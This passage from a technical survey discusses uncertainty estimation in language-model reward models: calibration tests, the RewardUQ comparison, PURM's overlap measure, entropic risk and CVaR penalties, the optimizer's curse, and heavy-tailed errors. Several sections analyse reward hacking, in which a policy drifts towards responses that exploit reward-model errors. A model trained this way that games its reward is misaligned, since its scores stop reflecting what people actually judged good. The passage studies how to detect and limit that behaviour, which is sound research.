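The formula for u can detect novelty only if the novelty changes z. A reward model trained on answers with genuine citations might learn a feature for "contains citations". An answer with invented citations could then produce almost the same z as a genuine one, and so almost the same mean and the same small u. Training did not push the network to learn the distinction, because it never helped predict a training label.

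The uncertainty u also scales with the size of z, so halving every feature halves u, whatever H is. If an unfamiliar text activates the network's features only weakly, the Bayesian head will assign it less uncertainty than a familiar text.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found a related problem in classification, where a training loss that pulls the features of each class towards a common centre made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. It recommends making novelty detection a training goal of its own. However, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a detector trained on examples of unfamiliar data is likely to do very well on the kinds it trained on and fail on others.

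A response's distance from the training data and the reward ensemble's disagreement about it can move in opposite directions. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares policies trained with different KL coefficients. At each higher coefficient, the features of the policy's responses were closer to the average of the reward model's training examples, but the ensemble disagreed more about the responses. The paper suggests that the uncertainty came from low diversity among the responses. A simpler reason to distrust this distance is that the average of several clusters of training examples can lie in a gap with no examples.

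### Calibration and confident mistakes

The most common test is the expected calibration error. It sorts predicted preference probabilities into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often people actually chose that response:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 75% and match people's choices 70% of the time, while another 400 have an average confidence of 90% and match 80% of the time. The calibration error, weighted by the share of predictions in each group, is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

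A model can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. *RewardUQ* counts every pair of responses in both orders, because the order is arbitrary, so a model that predicts 50% for every pair has a calibration error of exactly zero. The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. Hahami and colleagues recommend training with it and keeping annotators' degrees of confidence.

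Good calibration doesn't show that ensemble disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty either. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* describes ensembles whose average predictions for pairs of summaries were well calibrated. But on synthetic data labeled by a reward model trained on all the human data, the rank correlation between the ensembles' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36, where 1 is perfect. In another experiment, limited to 4,096 human labels, labeling the comparisons with the most disagreement worked no better than labeling comparisons chosen at random.

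The natural way to test a predicted range is to check its coverage, which is how often it contains the true value. A 90% interval should have 90% coverage. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which estimates how much individual users care about different reward objectives, reports 88.9% coverage after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The users were simulated and followed the model's own assumptions, so these results test the calculation but not how well the model describes real people. The intervals also showed little sign of narrowing between 10 and 25 comparisons.

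Nobody observes the true reward of real people, so *RewardUQ* tests bounds on the preference probability instead. If the reward intervals for two responses are 0.5 to 1.5 and −0.5 to 0.5, the difference between the rewards lies between 0 and 2. The probability of preferring the first response then lies between s(0) = 50% and s(2) = 88%, where s is the logistic function. *RewardUQ* groups the upper bounds into bins and adds to the error only where the observed frequency exceeds them, so bounds of 0% and 100% always pass.

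To penalise such useless bounds, *RewardUQ* also checks whether confident predictions are the correct ones. A prediction is confident if the two reward intervals do not overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of pairs that the model ranks correctly and incorrectly, and let CT and CF be the numbers of confident predictions among them. The main score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident about 48 of those and 4 of its 20 mistakes. It scores 48/84 − 4/36 = 0.46. Without an uncertainty estimate, the same model would be confident about everything and score 0.40, so useful intervals help. But a model that ranked 90 pairs correctly and had no uncertainty estimate would score 0.62. The score depends at least as much on accuracy as on the quality of the intervals.

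This test also counts disagreement between people as model error. Suppose unlimited data show that people prefer one response 60% of the time. The correct reward gap is then 0.41, and the model should be confident in it because no epistemic uncertainty remains. The test will still record a confident mistake whenever the label favors the other response, which happens 40% of the time.

A more direct test of epistemic uncertainty compares familiar data with unfamiliar data. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, epistemic uncertainty should be low inside the training set and high outside it. The usual measure is AUROC, here the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. When *probly* (2026) ran this test on image classifiers, ensembles clearly beat a single model. Evidential networks, which are trained to predict their own uncertainty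 in one pass, were among the worst. A Gaussian reward model also predicts its variance in one pass, though it is trained with a different loss, so it's worth checking for the same weakness.

### Four methods compared in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty in reward models for language.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
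| Ensemble of heads | Spread of 20 small networks on fixed features | 32B |
| LoRA ensemble | Spread of 8 sets of added weights | 4B |
| Dropout | Spread of 20 passes, each with random features switched off | 4B |
| Bayesian linear head | The formula for u | 32B |

The dropout method uses a language model trained by direct preference optimisation and computes each response's reward by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under the reference policy. The other three methods train a separate reward model.

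The base models came from two families. The Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, are general language models. The Skywork models, with 0.6 to 8 billion, are Qwen3 models already trained to score responses using about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained each combination of method and base model on three datasets of roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench.

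No method was consistently best. The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The results also depended heavily on the starting model. With Qwen3, the two fixed-feature methods did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adjust the features during training. Starting from Skywork helped the fixed-feature methods most, as expected if the quality of their features limits the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

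Some of this gain comes from the Skywork versions ranking more pairs correctly, which improves the ranking score even without better intervals. The Bayesian head's Hessian is also computed only from the comparisons used to fit the head, not the 26 million pairs that shaped the Skywork features, so u is hard to interpret as the uncertainty left after all the data.

Larger base models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration differed little between methods, and the expected calibration error was usually below 0.10. However, the bounds from the ensemble of heads were much less well calibrated with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the base model. The intervals extend two standard deviations either side of the mean for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. These multipliers are a choice,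 and different ones would change which predictions count as confident and might change how the methods rank.

The study included no mean-variance models such as PURM and trained no policies. It therefore can't show whether an ensemble estimates uncertainty better than a second output for the variance does, or whether a higher ranking score leads to less reward hacking.

### PURM with reversed labels and unfamiliar domains

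Sun and colleagues compared PURM, a mean-variance model, with ensembles. In one test, they reversed the labels on a growing share of the training comparisons. In the other, the models scored responses from domains that the training data did not cover. They reported that PURM's uncertainty estimates responded sensibly to both changes and were better than those of the ensembles.

The label test suits PURM better than it suits an ensemble. If people prefer a response with probability p and a fraction f of the labels is reversed, the training data show it winning with probability

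p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

If one response is preferred with probability p = 0.9, reversing 20% of the labels lowers that probability to 0.74, and reversing half lowers it to 0.5. The Bradley–Terry score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.05 and then to 0. With plenty of data, every member of an ensemble learns the same smaller gap, so their disagreement need not grow. This is correct for an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because the reversed labels add noise without removing much evidence. The variance predicted by a mean-variance model should increase, because it describes noise in the judgements.

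In unfamiliar domains, by contrast, an ensemble should do well, while nothing in PURM's loss makes the variance grow away from the training data. PURM's success in this test is therefore more surprising and more valuable. It may succeed because its predicted means bunch together when a text has little in common with the training data. This would raise PURM's uncertainty even if σ stayed the same, because Sun and colleagues do not use σ itself as the measure.

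### Overlap as a substitute for σ

Sun and colleagues found that a larger σ does not always mean more uncertainty. A standard deviation of 2 makes the ranking of two responses doubtful if their mean rewards differ by 1, but hardly matters if they differ by 20. σ also has no fixed unit, as Fang and colleagues proved for the Thurstone model.

Their substitute is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions p and q overlap:

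BC = ∫ √(p(r) q(r)) dr

It is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. For two Gaussians it equals

BC = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4(σ₁² + σ₂²))

The uncertainty of a response is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of a set of other responses. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the overlap unchanged, so the measure doesn't depend on the units of reward. But adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can change the measure if the set contains responses to other prompts.

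The first factor is largest when the two standard deviations are equal so, oddly, a response can count as more certain because its σ is unusually large. The second factor causes a more serious problem. The table shows the average overlap for five responses when every response in the comparison set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Response | Mean | σ | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
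| Typical | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Same mean, larger σ | 0 | 3 | 0.77 |
| High score | 3 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Extreme score | 6 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Extreme score, larger σ | 6 | 3 | 0.31 |

The typical response counts as the most uncertain and the extreme one as almost perfectly certain. This makes sense if the predicted distributions are right, because a response with a mean of 6 will almost always beat one with a mean of 0. But reward hacking produces extreme scores where the predictions are wrong. A penalty on overlap would barely change the score of such a response, while lowering the scores of ordinary ones. In the last row, σ itself would at least have indicated that the prediction was uncertain.

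*Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses the same average overlap in a setting that suits it better. An algorithm repeatedly tries several options with unknown payoffs, and the overlap shows whether it can yet distinguish the best options from their closest rivals. Each distribution describes what the algorithm has learned about an option and narrows as it tries that option again, so low overlap between two options reflects accumulated evidence. In PURM, by contrast, a response that nobody has judged can have low overlap with all the others simply because the network extrapolated to a high mean.

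PURM's comparison set also changes during policy training. Suppose it contains the policy's recent responses, and the policy starts producing an exploit that scores 6 while ordinary responses score 0, all with a σ of 1. The first exploit has an average overlap of 0.01. Its overlap rises to about 0.5 when half of the recent responses use it, and to 0.9 when nine in ten do. The measure therefore flags the exploit only after the policy has largely adopted it. Ordinary responses, now rare, have an overlap of about 0.11 and count as certain. The measure now reflects how common a kind of response is, which has little to do with how much evidence supports its score.

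A gradual drift is even harder to detect. If the policy's scores rise slowly, so that each new response is only 0.5 above the recent ones, its overlap with them stays at 0.97 as the mean rises from 0 to 6. The change would show up against a comparison set fixed at the start, but it would look like falling uncertainty.

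## Turning mean and variance into a cautious objective

A policy optimiser needs one number for each action, so engineers must combine the mean and variance into a single effective reward. The simplest way is to ignore the variance. The expected value of a Gaussian reward is μ, whatever σ is, and the KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward. The policy that maximises expected reward minus this penalty therefore depends only on the means. If the model is right, avoiding variance lowers the average reward.

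There are three common reasons to use a cautious objective. People may care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about gaining equally good ones. The model's mean and variance may be wrong. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also favours overestimates, even if no individual score is biased.

### When extra reward matters less

A concave utility function describes someone for whom an extra unit of reward matters less when reward is already high. A convenient example is the exponential utility −exp(−r/β), which gets closer to a straight line as β increases. *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) traces its use in sequential decisions to Howard and Matheson in 1972.

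Expected utility is hard to compare with a reward, so we convert it into the certain reward that would have the same utility:

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This is the entropic risk measure. For a coin flip between rewards of 0 and 2, it is 0.57 at β = 1, although the average reward is 1.

For a Gaussian reward the expectation has an exact solution. The exponent in the integral is −r/β − (r − μ)²/2σ², and completing the square turns it into

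−(r − μ + σ²/β)² / 2σ² − μ/β + σ²/2β²

The first term is another Gaussian with the same variance, so it integrates to 1 once we include the normalising constant. The expectation is exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), and taking −β times its logarithm gives

effective reward = μ − σ²/2β

Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the effective reward. This is useful for rewards learned from comparisons, whose zero point is arbitrary. A logarithmic utility would give different rankings for different zero points.

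However, comparisons between two responses don't show how people feel about a gamble between a very good response and a very bad one. The curvature of the utility function describes this attitude, so an engineer who picks β makes a judgement that the data neither support nor contradict. If the scores already reflected people's attitudes to such gambles, applying a concave function to them would count the risk twice.

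### An adversary who pays to lower the reward

Hahami and colleagues reach the same formula without assuming a concave utility. Their concern is that the predicted distribution p may be wrong. They imagine an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q, at a cost that depends on how far Q is from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

minimise over Q: E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)

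A small β makes changes cheap, so the adversary can do more damage. The solution uses the same trick as the optimal policy for a KL-penalised objective. Define Q*(r) as p(r) exp(−r/β), divided by a constant that makes it sum to one. Then

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The last term doesn't depend on Q, and the KL divergence from Q* is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)], the entropic risk measure again.

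When p is Gaussian, Q* has the same variance as p and a mean of μ − σ²/β. The adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β, and the penalty for doing so adds back half that amount, which leaves an effective reward of μ − σ²/2β. For a response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, at β = 1, the adversary lowers the mean by 2.25 to −0.25 and the penalty adds back 1.125, so the effective reward is 0.875.

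The adversary can lower the expected reward substantially only where p is already wide. In the earlier example, three models scored a worthless response at about 3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Moving the mean to 0 would add a KL term of 450β. At β = 1, the penalty on this response is only 0.005, so the cautious objective does almost nothing to correct confident mistakes.

### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

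Suppose ten actions are equally good and each score is the true value plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every score is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is too high by 1.54 on average. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three actions and about 2 with thirty. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs whenever a decision-maker takes noisy estimates at face value and picks the best one.

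The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) found, in corrected figures for three options, that average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when neighbouring true values are 1 apart, and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% in the first case and 98% in the second.

Disappointment alone doesn't mean the choice was wrong. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest score is still the best choice. If some scores are noisier than others, it can be a bad choice. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about Smith and Winkler's result, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label that reads 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference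 between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of those labels reads 60, so choosing by label yields 45 coins instead of 50.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the scores with Bayes' rule before choosing. Suppose that true values across actions have a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance τ², and that a score V has noise with variance s². The posterior mean, which is the expected true value given the score, is

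m + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] (V − m)

This moves a score towards m, and moves it further when the noise is large. The label of 60 has a noise variance of 66.5. If true contents average 45 coins with a standard deviation of 5, and we treat the dice noise as Gaussian, the posterior mean is about 49, so the accurate box is now the better choice.

If the assumed distributions of true values and noise are correct, the posterior mean has no selection bias, because it equals the expected true value given any set of scores, including scores we used to choose the action. If the true values and the noise both have variance 1 and m is 0, the best of ten scores averages 2.18, and half of that is true value, as in Gao and colleagues' noisy case. The posterior mean and the chosen action's true value both average 1.09.

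The answer depends on the assumed distribution of true values. If the boxes' contents had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, the label of 60 would shrink only to 54 and would still be the highest. Hierarchical models estimate this distribution from the scores themselves. For example, if many scores have a variance of 5 and noise accounts for 4, the true values have a variance of about 1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes another paper that reached much the same hierarchical Bayesian solution a year after Smith and Winkler.

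### When a variance penalty repairs the mean

A variance penalty can correct some of the selection bias if nobody has shrunk the means. Suppose a response has a true value v and its score has Gaussian noise with variance s². The optimal policy multiplies the response's reference probability by exp(score/β), which on average equals

exp(v/β) · exp(s²/2β²)

The second factor is the inflation due to noise. At β = 1, a standard deviation of 1.5 inflates a response's weight by a factor of about 3 on average, and a standard deviation of 0.1 inflates it by 0.5%. Subtracting s²/(2β) from the score cancels the inflation exactly. This is the same penalty as in the entropic formula.

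The cancellation holds only on average. A Bayesian adjustment also depends on the score itself. If m = 0 and both variances are 1, a score of 2 shrinks to 1 and a score of −2 rises to −1. A penalty of 1 would give the correct value for the first score but lower the second to −3.

If the mean is a correct posterior mean, the selection effect is no reason to subtract more. In a Bayesian linear head, for instance, training pulls the weights towards zero, so the mean is already shrunk to some extent. An ensemble's average may be shrunk much less, depending on how its members were regularised. The same λ could therefore correct one model's scores but make another's too low.

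### Caution when no more data will arrive

A policy that learns from a fixed dataset can't check its guesses, and many researchers take this as a reason for pessimism. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested that argument in a simple setting. Each action has a fixed number n of noisy observations, and the algorithm picks the action with the highest

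sample mean + α/√n

A negative α penalises actions with few observations, a positive α favours them, and α = 0 uses the sample mean alone. Xiao and colleagues proved that all three versions have the best possible worst-case performance, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α isn't too far from zero. They also proved that no algorithm can be close to optimal on every individual problem.

A pessimistic algorithm works when the data thoroughly cover at least one good action, because it can find that action and stay with it. If the data thoroughly cover all the bad actions, an optimistic algorithm works because it can rule them out and try one of the others.

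The condition for optimism is much harder to meet when there are many actions. Xiao and colleagues compared the guarantees for problems in which a random subset of actions has unlimited data and each of the others has one observation. Pessimism has the better guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases when five of ten actions have unlimited data, but in only 50% when one of two does. These percentages come from comparing upper bounds on the losses, but in simulations with two actions, each approach was also equally likely to do better.

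Xiao and colleagues then proposed a criterion that does favour pessimism. It measures an algorithm's loss on each problem relative to how hard it is to predict the best action's value from the data. An algorithm is therefore penalised less for missing an excellent action with hardly any data than for missing one with plenty.

Language models can produce an enormous number of responses, and preference datasets usually include many decent ones. This resembles the situation in which pessimism does well. But the result assumes that the number of observations for each action is known, and it covers only uncertainty from limited data, not disagreement between annotators.

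### Mean, worst-case and variance-weighted rules

Before Hahami and colleagues' derivation, researchers mainly combined an ensemble's scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus λ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues show how each rule follows from the entropic formula.

As β goes to infinity, the penalty prevents the adversary from changing the distribution, and the effective reward becomes the mean. As β goes to zero, the penalty vanishes and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. For a Gaussian, the variance-weighted rule gives the effective reward exactly, with λ = 1/(2β).

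Suppose eight of an ensemble's ten members score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

| β | Entropic formula applied to the ten scores | Gaussian formula, μ − σ²/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.91 |

The two agree when β is large. At β = 0.2, the Gaussian formula gives a value far below −2, the lowest score from any member.

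Despite this, Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles. The entropic formula, applied directly to a few scores, is too optimistic on average because a small sample often misses the worst possibilities. It is also very sensitive to a single low score when β is small.

The lowest-score rule has a different drawback: it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. For Gaussian scores, the lowest of five members averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten averages 1.54 below. The rule also discards every other score, which Hahami and colleagues offer as a reason it can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors.

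### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

Other cautious rules measure the low end of the reward distribution directly. The 10% quantile is the reward that the response has a 10% chance of falling below. CVaR at 10% is the average reward within that worst tenth. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) places both among the risk criteria from operations research, along with exponential utility and variance penalties.

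For a Gaussian reward and a worst fraction a, the formulas are

quantile = μ + σ Φ⁻¹(a)

CVaR = μ − σ φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) / a

where φ is the standard normal density. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, give the CVaR formula for large losses, and reversing the sign gives this version for low rewards. At a = 10%, the quantile is μ − 1.28σ and CVaR is μ − 1.75σ.

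For a Gaussian, the quantile and CVaR both subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, so they differ only in the size of that multiple. CVaR at 10%, for example, equals the 4% quantile. With other distributions they can differ more, because a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. If the worst tenth of outcomes got ten times worse, CVaR would fall but the 10% quantile wouldn't change.

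The table applies the rules to three responses. The uncertain response has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the moderate one has 1.5 and 0.5, and the safe one has 1.2 and 0.1. A Gaussian has no lowest possible value, so the worst-case row uses the average lowest score from an ensemble of five. The last column gives the optimal policy at a KL coefficient of 1 if the reference policy produces all three equally often.

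| Rule | Uncertain | Moderate | Safe | Policy (%, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 49 / 30 / 22 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 25 / 41 / 34 |
| 10% quantile | 0.08 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 17 / 37 / 46 |
| Lowest of five | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 19 / 37 / 44 |
| 10% CVaR | −0.63 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 10 / 36 / 54 |

Ranking by the mean selects the uncertain response, the entropic rule selects the moderate one, and the other rules select the safe one. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives the same results as the entropic rule at β = 1. None of these choices is correct in itself. If the means are right and only average reward matters, the uncertain response is best.

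Changing the objective changes the policy less than it changes which response scores highest. Even under CVaR, the uncertain response still gets a tenth of the probability, because a KL coefficient of 1 keeps the policy close to the reference.

### The adversary's coefficient and the policy's

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary's penalty and the policy's KL penalty, so λ becomes 1/(2β) and engineers don't have to tune it separately. They acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal. The policy's coefficient sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy, while the adversary's reflects how much we trust the reward model. A more accurate reward model is therefore a reason to change the adversary's coefficient, even if the policy's stays the same.

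Suppose the policy's coefficient falls to 0.1. If the adversary's coefficient stays at 1, the effective rewards don't change and the moderate response gets 85% of the probability. If the adversary's coefficient also falls to 0.1, λ rises from 0.5 to 5. The effective rewards become −9.25, 0.25 and 1.15, and the safe response gets more than 99.9%.

The selection effect does give one reason to use the same coefficient. Noise inflates a response's weight more when the policy's β is small, and a penalty of σ²/(2β) cancels that inflation on average. But this holds only if the means have not been shrunk and σ² measures the noise in the score. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for a badly calibrated variance. Fixing λ at 1/(2β) removes that flexibility, so the variance must be accurate.

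### Why averaging over possible rewards gives a bonus

Averaging over the uncertainty may seem like the obvious Bayesian approach. One version treats exp(r/β) as proportional to the probability that a response is "optimal", then averages this probability over the possible rewards. The policy becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) E[exp(r/β)]

For a Gaussian reward, this is the optimal policy for an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty now adds as much to the effective reward as the earlier penalty subtracted, because an increase in reward raises the exponential more than an equal decrease lowers it. At β = 1, a guaranteed reward of 1 has a weight of 2.72, while a coin flip between 0 and 2 has an average weight of (1 + 7.39)/2, or about 4.2.

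The bonus comes from treating exp(r/β) as a probability. Maximising expected reward would not produce it, since that uses only the mean. The noise calculation led to a penalty because the score varied around a fixed true value, whereas here the true value varies around a fixed score.

In exploration, however, a bonus for uncertainty makes sense. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) use K-learning with a bonus proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) originally derived K-learning from an exponential utility that favours risk, which is the cautious utility with its sign reversed.

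In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, another always gives either 2 or −2, and several give slightly less than 1. The agent doesn't know whether the second action gives 2 or −2, but trying it once reveals which. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the agent has 100 attempts, trying that action first yields 48.5 more total reward on average than always taking the certain 1. Compared with the certain action, a bad result loses 3 once, while a good result gains 1 on every attempt.

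A language model that trains against a fixed reward model doesn't get this benefit. When it produces a response whose reward is uncertain, the reward model's mean and variance for that response stay the same, and nobody learns what people would have thought of it. A bonus for uncertainty would push the policy towards poorly understood responses without reducing the uncertainty about them.

The bonus can be useful when engineers plan to collect more judgements, because it picks out responses that might be very good. Another comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests combining the approaches by being optimistic when deciding which options to investigate, then penalising any remaining uncertainty when making the final choice.

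### Changing the units can reverse a choice

Comparisons don't determine the unit of reward, so a variance penalty with a fixed λ may lead to different choices under two models that fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose λ = 0.5 and one response has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, while another has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.1. Their effective rewards are 1.5 and 1.15, so the first response ranks higher.

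If every mean and standard deviation is tripled, the means become 6 and 3.6, and the variances become 9 and 0.9. The effective rewards are then 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 and 3.6 − 0.45 = 3.15, so the second response scores higher.

A penalty on the standard deviation doesn't have this problem. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by c gives

cμ − k(cσ) = c(μ − kσ)

so the order stays the same. With k = 1, the two responses have effective rewards of 1 and 0.88 before the change and 3 and 2.65 after it. Gaussian quantiles and CVaR have this form. The lowest score in an ensemble also keeps its order, since multiplying every member's scores by c multiplies the lowest one by c.

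The policy can change even if the order of the responses doesn't. At a KL coefficient of 1, the first response is 1.12 times as likely as the second before the change in units and 1.42 times as likely after it. Multiplying the KL coefficient by c would prevent this. It would also fix the entropic rule if its coefficient β equals the KL coefficient, because the whole expression μ − σ²/2β would then scale by c. But engineers could only make this correction if they knew that the units had changed.

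### Skewed errors

The Gaussian formula treats surprises in both directions alike. For other distributions, Hahami and colleagues expand the entropic risk measure into a series:

μ − σ²/2β + κ₃/6β² − κ₄/24β³ + …

Here κ₃ measures skew and is positive when the long tail lies on the high side. κ₄ is positive when extreme values in either direction are more common than under a Gaussian with the same variance. Both are zero for a Gaussian.

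Granados and colleagues describe an action that pays 10 with 10% probability and otherwise 0. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 9. At β = 10, the Gaussian formula gives 0.55. Adding the skew term raises this to 0.67, and the next term brings it to 0.65, which matches the exact answer. The Gaussian formula undervalues this action because most of the variance comes from the rare high payoff. For an action that usually does well but occasionally fails badly, the skew is negative and the formula can overvalue it.

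The corrections require good estimates of κ₃ and κ₄, which a small ensemble can't provide. The corrections also become large when β is small. At β = 1, the skew term for the same action is 12, although the action's highest possible reward is 10.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The predicted reward has a heavy lower tail if the chance of a value below −x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. E[exp(−r/β)] is then infinite and the entropic risk measure is minus infinity at every β, so it can't rank two such responses. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for these cases, since it is finite whenever the mean is.

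CVaR far into the tail is still accurate only if the assumed distribution is right. Norton and colleagues give a formula for CVaR under the Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. With three degrees of freedom and a variance of 1, the 10% CVaR is 1.68 below the mean, close to the Gaussian's 1.75. The 1% CVaR is 4.0 below the mean, compared with 2.7 for the Gaussian.

Errors in the score can also be heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error and prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. If the true value is light-tailed, those policies are no better than the reference in the limit.

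The proof raises the chance of scores above a threshold t to about c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, because rare events now contribute scores of at least t. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

Suppose P(score > t) = 1/t³ and c = 1. With t = 100, the policy produces scores above t 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.08. With t = 10,000, it produces them 0.01% of the time, and the KL divergence falls to 0.002 for the same gain. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, scores above 100 are so rare that producing them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 50.

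A variance penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. The effective reward μ − λσ² also has errors, and if those errors are heavy-tailed, the same theorem applies. The penalty helps only if σ² grows quickly enough on the responses with extreme errors.

Bayesian shrinkage can handle heavy-tailed noise, but the Gaussian formula for it doesn't work. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 3. If the noise is Gaussian, a score of 10 implies an expected true value of 2.5, and a score of 20 implies 5. If the noise follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the expected true values are about 0.4 and 0.2. The higher score now implies a lower expected true value because an error is by far the most likely explanation for it.

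Putting an upper limit on the reward also rules out Kwa and colleagues' worst case, but they warn that this can create a new error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent whose rewards are limited has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly Gaussian, though the pattern was less clear for random strings of tokens. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. A more powerful search might find worse cases.

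Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, which independent, light-tailed errors don't explain. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors depend on true quality. In their example, true values have a standard Gaussian distribution. Scores are exact except for those of mediocre responses, with true values between −1 and 1, which have noise with a variance of 4. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, yet scores above 5 come from mediocre responses more than 10,000 times as often as from excellent ones.

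Knowing the correct variance would solve this particular problem. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.5, a policy trained on the raw scores produces responses with an average true value of about 0.5. Subtracting σ²/(2β) lowers the noisy scores by 4, which cancels their inflated weight and raises the average true value to 2.

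## Reward uncertainty over whole policies and in control tasks

The formulas for cautious effective rewards treat one action at a time. But a robot takes hundreds of actions in a run, and its success depends on the return, the sum of the rewards. The uncertainty of that sum depends on how the errors in the rewards are correlated, which a separate variance for each state and action doesn't specify.

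### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, with no discounting, and the predicted reward at every step has a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of the return is the sum of the variances at each step plus twice the sum of the covariances between all pairs of steps. If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero, so the return has a variance of 100 × 0.01 = 1 and a standard deviation of 1. But the model might make one error that affects every step equally, for example by overvaluing a fast gait. In that case the errors never cancel, and the return has a standard deviation of 100 × 0.1 = 10.

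A Gaussian reward model outputs the same means and variances in both cases. Even a weak correlation makes a large difference. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the return is 3.3.

Choosing whether to penalize variance or standard deviation at each step means making an assumption about how reward errors are correlated across steps. Over 100 steps with a reward variance of 0.01 each, a variance penalty with weight λ subtracts λ in total. This matches a penalty on the variance of the return if the errors are independent, but is 100 times too small if one error affects every step. Subtracting k standard deviations at each step removes 10k in total, which is correct for a fully shared error but ten times too large for independent errors.

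The uncertainty of the return also depends on whether the reward is random or just unknown. A robot that stays in one state for 100 steps gets 100 independent draws if the reward varies randomly between visits. If the reward is fixed but unknown because data are scarce, the robot's return includes the same error 100 times. Passing through 100 states with unrelated errors would make the return less uncertain, even though the variance at each step would be the same.

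### The change from the reference policy

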